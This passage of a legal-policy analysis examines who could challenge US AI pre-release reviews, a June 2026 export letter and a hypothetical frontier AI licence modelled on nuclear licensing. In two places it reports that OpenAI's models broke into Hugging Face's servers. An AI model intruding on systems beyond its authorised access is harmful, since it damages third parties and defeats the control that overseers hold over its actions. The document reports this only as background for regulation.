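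Tillipman expects the pressure to come from government purchasing instead. The leading developers all want federal contracts, and an agency can favor bidders whose models have gone through the review, then later require it of all bidders. She compares this with FedRAMP, a security program for cloud services that began as guidance to agencies. It soon became a practical requirement for selling to them, and Congress eventually wrote it into law.

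For 18 days in June, exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 legally required a license, so the label "de facto" was too weak. Since then, the case for calling the system licensing has depended on what developers think would happen if they refused a review. OpenAI's limited release is good evidence that a request can work much like an order. If a developer declined the review and released a powerful model without consequences, that would be evidence against calling the system licensing.

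The executive order's disclaimer limits only the section that creates the framework and leaves Commerce's export powers unchanged, so it does not settle the matter. The clause beginning "nothing" in the 1982 Nuclear Waste Policy Act, on which Justice Gorsuch relied, has the same weakness.

### What a challenger would need

Someone who wants to contest a nuclear license can find the proceeding, ask to join it, and identify which decision to challenge in court, but the AI arrangement offers very little opportunity to do these things.

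| | NRC license | Voluntary AI review | June 12 export letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Published in the Federal Register | No public notice of individual reviews | Private letter to the company |
| Docket | Public, with some documents protected | None open to the public | None open to the public |
| Hearing | For those who gain admission | None guaranteed in the executive order | None for outsiders |
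| Final order | The grant or denial of the license | Possibly none | Probably the letter itself |
| Review clause | Hobbs Act | None, so the Administrative Procedure Act applies by default | None, and Congress excluded the Administrative Procedure Act |

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a decision is usually final if it completes the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. The June letter was probably final, since Anthropic would have risked penalties by ignoring it. The result of a voluntary review is harder to classify, because the NSA can label a model "covered" but the executive order attaches no legal duty to the label. If the developer then delays the release or limits it to a few customers, the government can argue that this was a private business decision.

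That argument also affects standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who blamed federal officials for the removal of their social media posts lacked standing. They had not shown that the platforms acted because of government pressure rather than their own judgment. A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 would have had better evidence, because OpenAI said publicly that the government had asked for the limited release. The customer would still have needed to identify an agency decision for a court to review.

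The executive order also provides that it creates no right enforceable against the government. This prevents lawsuits based on the order alone, but it does not take away rights under other laws. A company that loses a federal contract could still challenge the terms of the competition, though Tillipman thinks such a challenge might not reach the classified benchmark behind those terms.

Someone who thinks the government let a *dangerous* model through has even less basis for a lawsuit. If officials test a model and raise no objection, the developer releases it, and there may be no government decision for a court to cancel.

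### The bar on reviewing export controls

Export decisions are easier to identify, but Congress has closed the usual route to court. A provision titled *Administrative procedure* (50 U.S.C. 4821, 2024) exempts Commerce's work under the main part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Commerce does not have to follow that act's rules on public comment, and a "person aggrieved" cannot sue under it.

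The two exceptions are for penalties under the export rules and under a related law on foreign boycotts. For example, Commerce must offer a company a hearing before fining it for breaking the export rules. Neither exception would have helped Anthropic in June, because the letter imposed a new license requirement and did not accuse the company of a violation.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims, as they did for the CIA employee in *Webster v. Doe*. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a closer precedent. A law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online challenged the 1990s export controls on encryption, and the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. A developer or user could make a similar claim about an AI model, although a court might treat the model's numerical weights differently from code that people write and read.

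Ultra vires review also remains available. *Dart v. United States* (1988) arose under an earlier export statute that declared certain sanctions final and unreviewable. The D.C. Circuit granted relief anyway because an official had reversed an administrative judge's ruling when the statute allowed him only to affirm, modify or vacate it. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the same court rejected a broader claim under the current law. Commerce had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labor, and the company could not identify a clear limit that Commerce had crossed.

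The June letter could be challenged on several grounds. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

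These are good arguments that Commerce misread the statute, but an ultra vires claim needs a specific prohibition. The closest candidate is the section on emerging technologies that the letter cited. In it, Congress told the executive branch to identify such technologies through an interagency process that includes public comment, and then control those it identified. In July, Commerce's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

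A challenger could argue that Commerce had skipped a step Congress required. The government could reply that the letter also relied on a separate regulation about foreign military intelligence, and that this regulation was enough by itself. Mayer Brown thought it was a strange basis for a worldwide rule because it concerns particular countries. A court might agree and still see only a dispute over interpretation, as the Supreme Court did with Texas's claim about spent fuel.

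The challenger would have one advantage over Texas, which could have asked to intervene before the NRC. Commerce gave outsiders no such opportunity.

Another obstacle is the government's immunity from lawsuits. Congress waived it for most cases seeking a court order, but the waiver is in one of the sections that the export law excludes. Plaintiffs have traditionally gotten around this by suing the official personally responsible, on the theory that an official who exceeds the law is not acting for the government.

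### A customer and a developer in court

No judge ruled on the June letter. Legion LegalTech, which makes drafting software for litigators, was using Fable 5 for four large projects when it lost access. Legion's chief executive says in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), that the company received no notice and had no process for regaining access.

Legion sued on June 23. It argued that Commerce had exceeded what the export control statute, an emergency powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Section 4821 would have been a direct obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim. But Legion had a clear injury, and all its developers except Rothrock were based in Canada, so the letter probably covered them directly.

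Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, though it might have been able to continue. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man keep challenging his place on the No Fly List after the government had removed him, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back. Legion could have made the same argument, since Commerce was free to send its letter again. But the company had its model back, and a longer lawsuit would have cost money.

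Anthropic negotiated with Commerce over the June letter, but it had gone to court over an earlier dispute with the Defense Department. In February, during a disagreement over contract terms, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. The administration also ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. On August 27, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic. The judge found that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration's position and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) quotes the court calling the government's actions "illegal and baseless."

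The ruling suggests that a developer could sue if it suspected that an export letter was retaliation for its speech, although the case did not concern export controls. Such retaliation violates the Constitution, so section 4821 would not bar the claim. The company would know what it had said, what officials had said in the negotiations and when the government acted.

A customer such as Legion has none of these advantages. It can show that it lost money, but courts generally do not let people sue over a violation of someone else's rights, and it may know nothing about the negotiations. Legion learned of the June letter when its software stopped working, whereas a nuclear plant's neighbors get public notice and a chance to petition.

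### The lawsuit for the framework's text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, is trying to make the framework public. It filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1, arguing that "courts cannot review action they cannot identify." Anyone can request records under FOIA and sue if an agency refuses, without showing any stake in the subject. FOIA still applies to export controls because Congress did not include it among the provisions that section 4821 excludes, but another part of the export law protects license applications from disclosure.

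In September, the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of a related cybersecurity program, the identity of the trusted partners and the government's legal authority. On October 30, the government withheld everything it had found, 30 records with a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

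- the framework itself, seven pages dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, which name partners cleared for early access

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

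One of those reasons looks vulnerable. The government withheld the framework partly under the FOIA exemption for classified national security information, but a White House official had called it unclassified in August. An agency may classify a document after someone requests it, but only under stricter conditions, so a judge could ask when and how the framework was classified. The government also claims that the framework reflects confidential advice and that a cybersecurity law protects it. To obtain any passage, Protect Democracy would have to defeat every ground that covers it.

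A victory could show whether the framework gives outsiders a procedure they can use and whether developers are as free to refuse as the administration says, but it would not cancel any decision about a model.

### Bills in Congress and the FCC

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute, and the proposals so far would open the courts to different people.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the export control law, so section 4821 would also apply to decisions under the new power unless Congress wrote an exception. Developers and customers would gain a clearer statute but still could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. They would also lose their argument that Commerce has no authority over remote access.

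In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm." They cited an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If Congress granted this power without a review clause, the Administrative Procedure Act would govern challenges in court. The developer and many customers who depended on the system could challenge a shutdown. People who feared the system would have much more trouble challenging a refusal to shut it down, because courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

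The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would instead require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying advanced systems, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. Under the default rules, a developer could contest an order or penalty against it. As under the current framework, a member of the public who opposed a deployment might have no approval to challenge, because the bill makes participation in the program the condition for deployment and does not require separate approval of each model.

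The Hobbs Act could apply to AI sooner through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), because the Act already covers FCC orders. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump directed the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on a national standard for AI model disclosures, which would override conflicting state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had already analyzed the legal problems in a leaked draft of the order, and he found the final version virtually the same in substance.

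If the FCC adopted such a standard, developers, states and advocacy groups that had commented on it and were harmed by it could normally challenge it under the Hobbs Act. The challenge could be serious, because Congress gave the FCC power over communication by wire and radio, which does not include building an AI model.

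## Contesting a frontier AI license under the nuclear rule

Suppose Congress created a frontier AI license and copied its procedure from nuclear law. No court has applied *NRC v. Texas* to such a license, so the results below are inferences, mostly from nuclear cases. The statute, the application and the challengers are hypothetical.

### The statute and the application

The imaginary statute has three provisions:

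> No one may release a covered AI model without a license. The agency shall grant a license if it finds that the release will not endanger public safety or national security. On request, the agency shall hold a hearing for anyone whose interest the application may affect, and shall admit that person as a party. A party aggrieved by the agency's final order may challenge it in a court of appeals within 60 days.

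The middle paragraph adapts the hearing provision, and the last one adapts the Hobbs Act. The agency has also copied the NRC's admission rules, so a petitioner needs an affected interest and at least one admissible contention. The U.S. Supreme Court left open the possibility of looser requirements in some informal proceedings, but that would not help outsiders here, because the Court based the intervention requirement on the language that Congress has now copied.

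A developer applies to offer a new model to 40 American companies, which will reach it through the developer's servers. In the public part of the application, the developer reports that the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software but failed in all 200 attempts to attack the equipment that controls water treatment plants. The detailed results are confidential. Even so, outsiders would know more than they did in 2026. That October, Conner still considered it an open question which models the administration's framework covered.

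### How far each challenger gets

| Challenger | Affected interest | Contention | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Fails, because its interest is commercial | Could write a strong one | Only over its exclusion |
| State | Passes, through its own water plants | Passes, with test results from an earlier model | Can challenge the license |
| Safety research group | Fails without an exposed member | Could write a strong one | Only over its exclusion |
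| Person near the data center | Probably fails | Fails as outside the scope | Only over its exclusion |
| Worker whose job is at risk | Fails | Fails as immaterial | Only over its exclusion |
| Business denied the model | Might pass | Fails as immaterial | Only over its exclusion |

The rival developer may be the best-qualified critic, because it has trained and tested similar models. But it mainly stands to lose customers, and the D.C. Circuit has let the NRC exclude a company with a purely commercial interest. The rival would do better to argue that someone could use the model to break into the rival's servers. This risk is plausible after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, but the rival would have to show why this particular model puts it at risk.

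The state has the best chance because it runs water treatment plants, and an attack on them would damage its own property. It cannot point to a facility within its borders, as it could with a reactor, and the Supreme Court repeated in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) that a state cannot sue the federal government just to protect its citizens.

The state hires a security firm to test the developer's previous model, which is already on sale, against the same kind of equipment. The firm uses better tools than the developer did and produces 11 working attacks in 200 attempts. The state contends that the developer tested the new model with weak tools and so underestimated what an attacker could do with it. The developer will reply that the new model has stronger safeguards, which the state cannot check. That dispute should be resolved at the hearing, so the board should probably admit the contention.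 The state then becomes a party and can challenge the license in court if it loses the hearing.

The safety research group could have written the same contention, perhaps with better evidence. It has staff and donors but no members, so it would need an injury of its own. After *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the money it spends studying the model does not count as one. A membership group could name a more exposed member, such as an engineer who runs a small town's water system. If the board admitted the state, the research group could also ask for discretionary intervention, assuming the agency had copied that rule.

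The neighbor lives half a mile from the data center and objects to its generator noise and water use. If she lived that close to a reactor, she would almost certainly have an affected interest. But this license covers only the model's release, and the data center will operate whether or not the agency grants it. She could argue that more customers will mean more noise, but that contention would be outside the scope of the proceeding because the agency need not make any finding about the site. An environmental review would probably not help her, since *Seven County* lets agencies leave out the effects of separate projects. She would have a better case against a license to *train* a model at a named data center, if the statute made the site's effects part of the decision.

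The worker handles claims for an insurer that is one of the 40 customers and plans to cut her team. NRC boards have generally treated lost income as outside the Atomic Energy Act's protection unless it results from radiation or environmental damage. The AI licensing statute is also about safety. Her injury also depends on her employer, which might buy another model and cut the team anyway. Even if the board accepted her interest, the effect on employment would not be material to a finding about public safety or national security.

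The business is a payments company that wanted to use the model to find flaws in its software, but the application doesn't list it as a customer. It has lost a commercial opportunity. It is also more exposed to attack than competitors that get the model, so it has a safety argument that a board might accept.

The contention is harder because the agency must decide whether releasing the model to these 40 companies is safe, and it can decide that without adding a forty-first. An objection that the release is too narrow is therefore immaterial. If the developer chose the list by itself, there may be no government decision to contest.

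### What nuclear licensing can take for granted

The NRC's 50-mile presumption for reactors works because radiation from an accident spreads from a known place. A model on a server can cause harm almost anywhere, so distance is a poor guide to who is at risk. A better measure would be what a person depends on. A statute could presume an affected interest for anyone who operates a kind of system that the developer's own tests show the model can attack. This could help the payments company and the water engineer. It would not help with a model that could assist in making a biological weapon, because nearly everyone is equally exposed to that risk.

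Courts can recognize an injury even if many people share it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over missing information about a lobbying group's finances, although every other voter lacked it too. The greater difficulty is that each person's chance of harm may be small and hard to estimate.

In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a case about a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, the D.C. Circuit held that an environmental group had standing even though the risk to each member was very small. One estimate put each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the agency's rule at 1 in 200,000. The court inferred that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would develop cancer as a result.

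An AI license might instead carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a disaster that injures one person in a hundred. Each person's risk would be 1 in 100,000, twice as high as in the pesticide case, and a group of the same size could expect five injuries on average. But the injuries would come all at once or not at all, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 no member would be hurt. A court that asks whether the license will probably injure *someone* in the group could therefore reach the opposite result from the pesticide case. Nobody can yet calculate such a probability for an AI model with much confidence.

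Nuclear accidents are also rare and severe, but the 50-mile presumption lets a reactor's neighbors establish standing without proving how likely an accident is. An AI statute could include a similar presumption for agency hearings, though the constitutional test would still apply in court.

The evidence is also harder to get. The rancher in the earlier example could hire a hydrologist to measure the groundwater, but an outsider cannot test a model that the developer has not released. The NRC's procedure for giving would-be parties access to sensitive information would partly solve this problem. According to the eCFR text, it covers safeguards information, which concerns physical security, and other sensitive unclassified information. The NRC has typically given people 10 days to request the second kind and its staff 10 days to answer. The procedure would not give access to classified material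 such as the NSA's benchmark for AI models. A developer would also have good reason to worry that outsiders might leak its trade secrets or the details of a successful attack.

SB 53, a California law from September 2025, could supply some evidence. As passed, it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, though they may redact trade secrets and security details. They must also report confidentially to a state office on the risks of using models internally, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority. California might therefore know more than a research group, although confidentiality rules could limit what it files in a federal proceeding.

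Outside researchers can also supply evidence. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and legal protection for people who look for them in good faith. Most of these reports would concern models already in use, and they could support a request to revoke a license or a contention about a successor model, as the security firm's tests did for the state.

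The simplest contention to write without inside information is a contention of omission. If the statute listed the required tests, an outsider could tell from the public summary whether one was missing. The developer could defeat the contention by running the test, but the agency would then have the result.

An admitted party would also need the developer's documents. The NRC's 2026 hearing rule is a poor model for this. Gayed reports that NRC staff no longer have to compile a hearing file, and that the rule generally excludes internal text and voice messages from the documents parties must disclose. Employees of an AI company might discuss a worrying test result mainly in such messages.

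Finally, models change after approval. The NRC noted in March 2026 that parties to its proceedings often file new contentions because the applicant has amended its application. AI developers adjust a model's instructions, safeguards and tools much more often than a utility rebuilds part of a reactor. Hearings would be almost continuous if every adjustment required a license amendment, but if none did, customers might soon be using a model quite different from the one the agency approved.

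A compromise rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets reactor owners make many changes without permission but requires a license amendment if, for example, a change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident. An AI version could require an amendment when a developer removes a safeguard, connects the model to a new kind of tool or finds that a test score has crossed a set limit. The weakness is that the developer would classify its own changes. An outsider who thought the developer had wrongly treated a change as minor could ask the agency to act, but could seldom get a court to review a refusal.

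Some releases also cannot be undone. If the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people could keep copies after a court canceled the license. A court might dismiss the challenge because it could no longer order a useful remedy. Licensing such releases could itself raise legal problems. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight releases.

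### A 30-day review and a 262-day hearing

Suppose the hypothetical license review takes 30 days, the longest period of early government access under the June 2026 executive order. The agency publishes its notice on day 0, and the developer gets its license and releases the model on day 30. The table compares day 30 with the NRC's hearing schedule, in force since December 3, 2026.

| Step | Standard track | Focused track | Expedited track |
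|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions due | Day 60 | Day 45 | Day 30 |
| Board rules on admission | Day 127 | Day 107 | About day 92 |
| Board decides admitted contentions | Day 262 | Day 217 | Day 147 to 162 |
| Time from release to that decision | 232 days | 187 days | 117 to 132 days |

The petition and decision dates come from Gayed. The dates for rulings on admission were calculated by adding up the lengths of the earlier steps. The Expedited date assumes that answers and replies take as long as they do on the other tracks.

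On the Standard track, the AI developer would release its model a month before petitions were due. Even on the Expedited track, petitions would be due on the day of the release.

The NRC avoids this conflict because a 262-day hearing fits within the 18 months (about 550 days) it has to decide on a new reactor. The AI agency would have to extend its review, shorten the hearing or hold it after the release.

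Extending the review to cover a Standard hearing would make it almost nine times as long. Opponents could cause a substantial delay even if the board rejected them all, because the agency would have to wait until day 127 for that decision.

Compressing the hearing to fit within 30 days would make it nearly useless. Dividing those days in the same proportions as the Standard track would leave seven days to file a petition, less than one day for the petitioner's reply and about 15 days to hear and decide the contentions. The state in the example could not have hired a firm and run its tests in a week.

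Holding the hearing after the release has a precedent. Since 1983, the NRC has been able to issue certain amendments to reactor licenses before a hearing if it finds they involve "no significant hazards consideration." But Congress meant this for changes the agency can confidently call minor, and a new frontier model may be hard to describe that way.

If the license were issued on day 30, a challenger who waited for the board to rule on admission could also miss the deadline for going to court. The 60 days to sue would end on day 90, but the board would not rule until about day 92, 107 or 127, depending on the track. A court might decide that the license was not yet a final order while the hearing request was pending, but the safest course, as with a nuclear license, would be to sue by day 90 and ask the court to wait for the board.

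Under the new rule, an admitted party that lost on day 262 would have 20 days to ask the commissioners for review. By the time a court heard the case, the developer might have replaced the model.

### Refusals and approvals

The developer avoids most of these problems because, as the applicant, it is already a party. It could challenge a refusal or an unwelcome condition in court, and it would have the test results and the money for a lawsuit.

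If the agency grants the license, only the state can challenge the approval, and only because it found a good expert in time. If the state had missed the deadline, nobody could have contested the approval in court under the review clause.

The difference would be greater if Congress also copied 28 U.S.C. 2348, another part of the Hobbs Act. That section lets people and associations affected by an agency's order join a lawsuit that someone else has brought over it. The safety research group might therefore be able to help defend a refusal after the developer sued, although a court could still ask it to show standing. It could not start a lawsuit over an approval.

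This gives the agency an incentive to approve doubtful applications, because an official who refuses one can expect to have to explain the decision in court, while an official who grants one usually will not. Officials also know that the public will blame them if an approved model causes a disaster, which may weaken the incentive. But fear of blame is most likely to make them cautious about dangers that people would notice and trace back to the license.

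Developers may also hesitate to sue. Anthropic negotiated over the June 2026 export letter instead of going to court, and a company that needs a license for each new model has reason to stay on good terms with the agency. The agency could avoid a lawsuit by never deciding. Since *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), the D.C. Circuit has heard claims that an agency has delayed unreasonably, but it often gives agencies considerable time.

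If the agency misses a 30-day deadline, it would be better for the statute to let the developer treat the delay as a refusal and appeal than to grant the license automatically. An automatic grant would allow the release of a model that the agency had never found safe.

### The effect on concentrated power

The narrow rule works worst when the agency and the developer agree for bad reasons. Officials might approve a model after the company quietly promises to give them special access, to slant the model's answers in their party's favor or to keep it from their critics. The company would have no reason to sue, and rivals and excluded customers couldn't sue because they lack party status. A few developers could gain control of the most capable models with the help of a regulator whose approvals no court reviews.

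The rule better protects a company from officials who block its models to punish it, because the company can challenge the refusal. The August 2026 ruling that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic shows why companies need that protection.

Letting many people challenge a license has dangers too. A rival could object to every release, since even a few months' delay might win it customers. State officials could obstruct a company that their party dislikes. Orrick's criticism of long nuclear hearings somewhat supports this worry. The NRC nevertheless describes contested hearings as "integral" to its decisions on applications.

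Hearing costs would affect companies unequally. According to Gayed, the NRC expects applicants, petitioners and the agency to spend $46.5 million a year on contested cases under its new rule, down from $59.9 million. The NRC expects 15 proceedings a year to draw hearing requests, so the average is about $3.1 million per proceeding. A leading AI developer could easily pay its share, but a startup might struggle. Expensive hearings could therefore strengthen the companies that licensing is supposed to restrain.

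Delay can also concentrate power. The hypothetical license covers only release, so the developer could keep using the model internally during a 262-day hearing. The government would probably have access for testing, but everyone else would have to wait. If the model helped the developer build the next model, the developer's lead could grow during the hearing.

On balance, having too few challengers is more dangerous than having too many. Rivals and hostile officials could do most of their harm by delaying a release, and a legislature can let people sue without letting them delay the release. Courts can then dismiss weak cases while customers use the model. There is no comparable remedy for a bad approval that nobody may challenge. A right to sue would not be enough to expose a secret promise, because courts normally review only the record the agency gives them. The statute should also require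 officials to record their contacts with the developer and list them in the public file.

### Rerunning the case with other designs

If Congress kept the 30-day review but dropped the admission requirement, any person adversely affected could sue within 60 days of the license, as long as someone had raised the objection with the agency in time.

The payments company would then have a good chance of reaching court, like the retailers in *R.J. Reynolds*. It would have to show that the agency caused its exclusion and that the developer would sell to it if the agency allowed it. The rival could rely on its lost sales but would face some contrary precedent. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. EPA* (1988), the D.C. Circuit turned away companies that stood to profit from stricter environmental rules for others. The state and a group with an exposed member could each sue without a contention.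 The research group without members would still lack standing, and the worker and the neighbor would still have trouble showing that the license caused their injuries.

This design would not delay the release. Opponents would have to sue by day 90, and the license would normally stay in force while the court considered the case, which could take a year or more. The main disadvantage is that no outsider would have tested the developer's evidence at a hearing. The court would have only the agency's record and whatever opponents had submitted within 30 days.

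Congress could instead choose some parties in advance. Each state could become a party by filing a notice, as could a public advocate with its own technical experts. Those experts would have security clearances and see the confidential test results from the first day. The research group could bring its findings to the advocate, which could question the developer's witnesses about them. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly asks developers of the riskiest models to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but it doesn't give those evaluators the right to sue that the advocate would have.

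A developer that keeps the model on its own servers could release it on day 30. The hearing would take place after the release, on the NRC's Expedited schedule, and end by day 162. If the opponents won, the agency could suspend access. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would have to wait for the decision, because nobody could reverse the release. This would delay publication by 117 to 132 days. The advocate might be reluctant to challenge the administration that appointed it, so the states' separate right to take part is important.

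The agency could also **settle the testing requirements in advance** through rulemaking. It would decide which tests every developer must run, what tools the testers must use and which results rule out a release. All six challengers could comment on the draft, and commenters with a real injury from the final rule could challenge it in court. Each license review would then check only whether the developer had followed the rule, which might be possible in 30 days. In the executive order on nuclear licensing, the president asked the NRC for a comparable process for "high-volume licensing" of small reactors.

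Writing the rule might take a year or more, but it would not delay each new model. The state could argue once, rather than in every application, that developers must test models with the best available tools. But the tests could become outdated. Someone who discovered a new kind of attack could not raise it in a licensing case and would have to ask the agency to change the rule. Opponents of the Texas storage site similarly could not use that case to dispute the NRC's general findings on long-term storage.

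| Design | Who can contest the license or its basis | Earliest release | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rule with the hearing first | The state | Day 262 on the Standard track if the board admits someone | Review by the commissioners and a court |
| Any person adversely affected | The state, the payments company, probably the rival, and a group with an exposed member | Day 30 | Lawsuits filed by day 90 |
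| States and an advocate as automatic parties | Every state and the advocate | Day 30 on the developer's servers, or day 147 to 162 for published weights | A hearing until day 147 to 162, then a court |
| Testing rule in advance | Injured commenters, who can challenge the rule | Day 30 | Narrow disputes over whether the developer followed the rule |

Congress could combine these designs. For example, it could have the agency set the tests by rule and let any person adversely affected sue if the agency ignored the results. It could also reserve the advocate for models whose developers want to publish the weights, because a mistake there would be permanent.

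The worker and the neighbor gain little from these changes, because their objections are not about what the agency decides. Congress could tell the agency to consider employment before it grants a license, but then almost every release would give thousands of workers a material objection. Job losses are easier to address through labor law. The neighbor would do better to contest the permits for the data center's construction, generators and water supply, which do apply to a fixed location.
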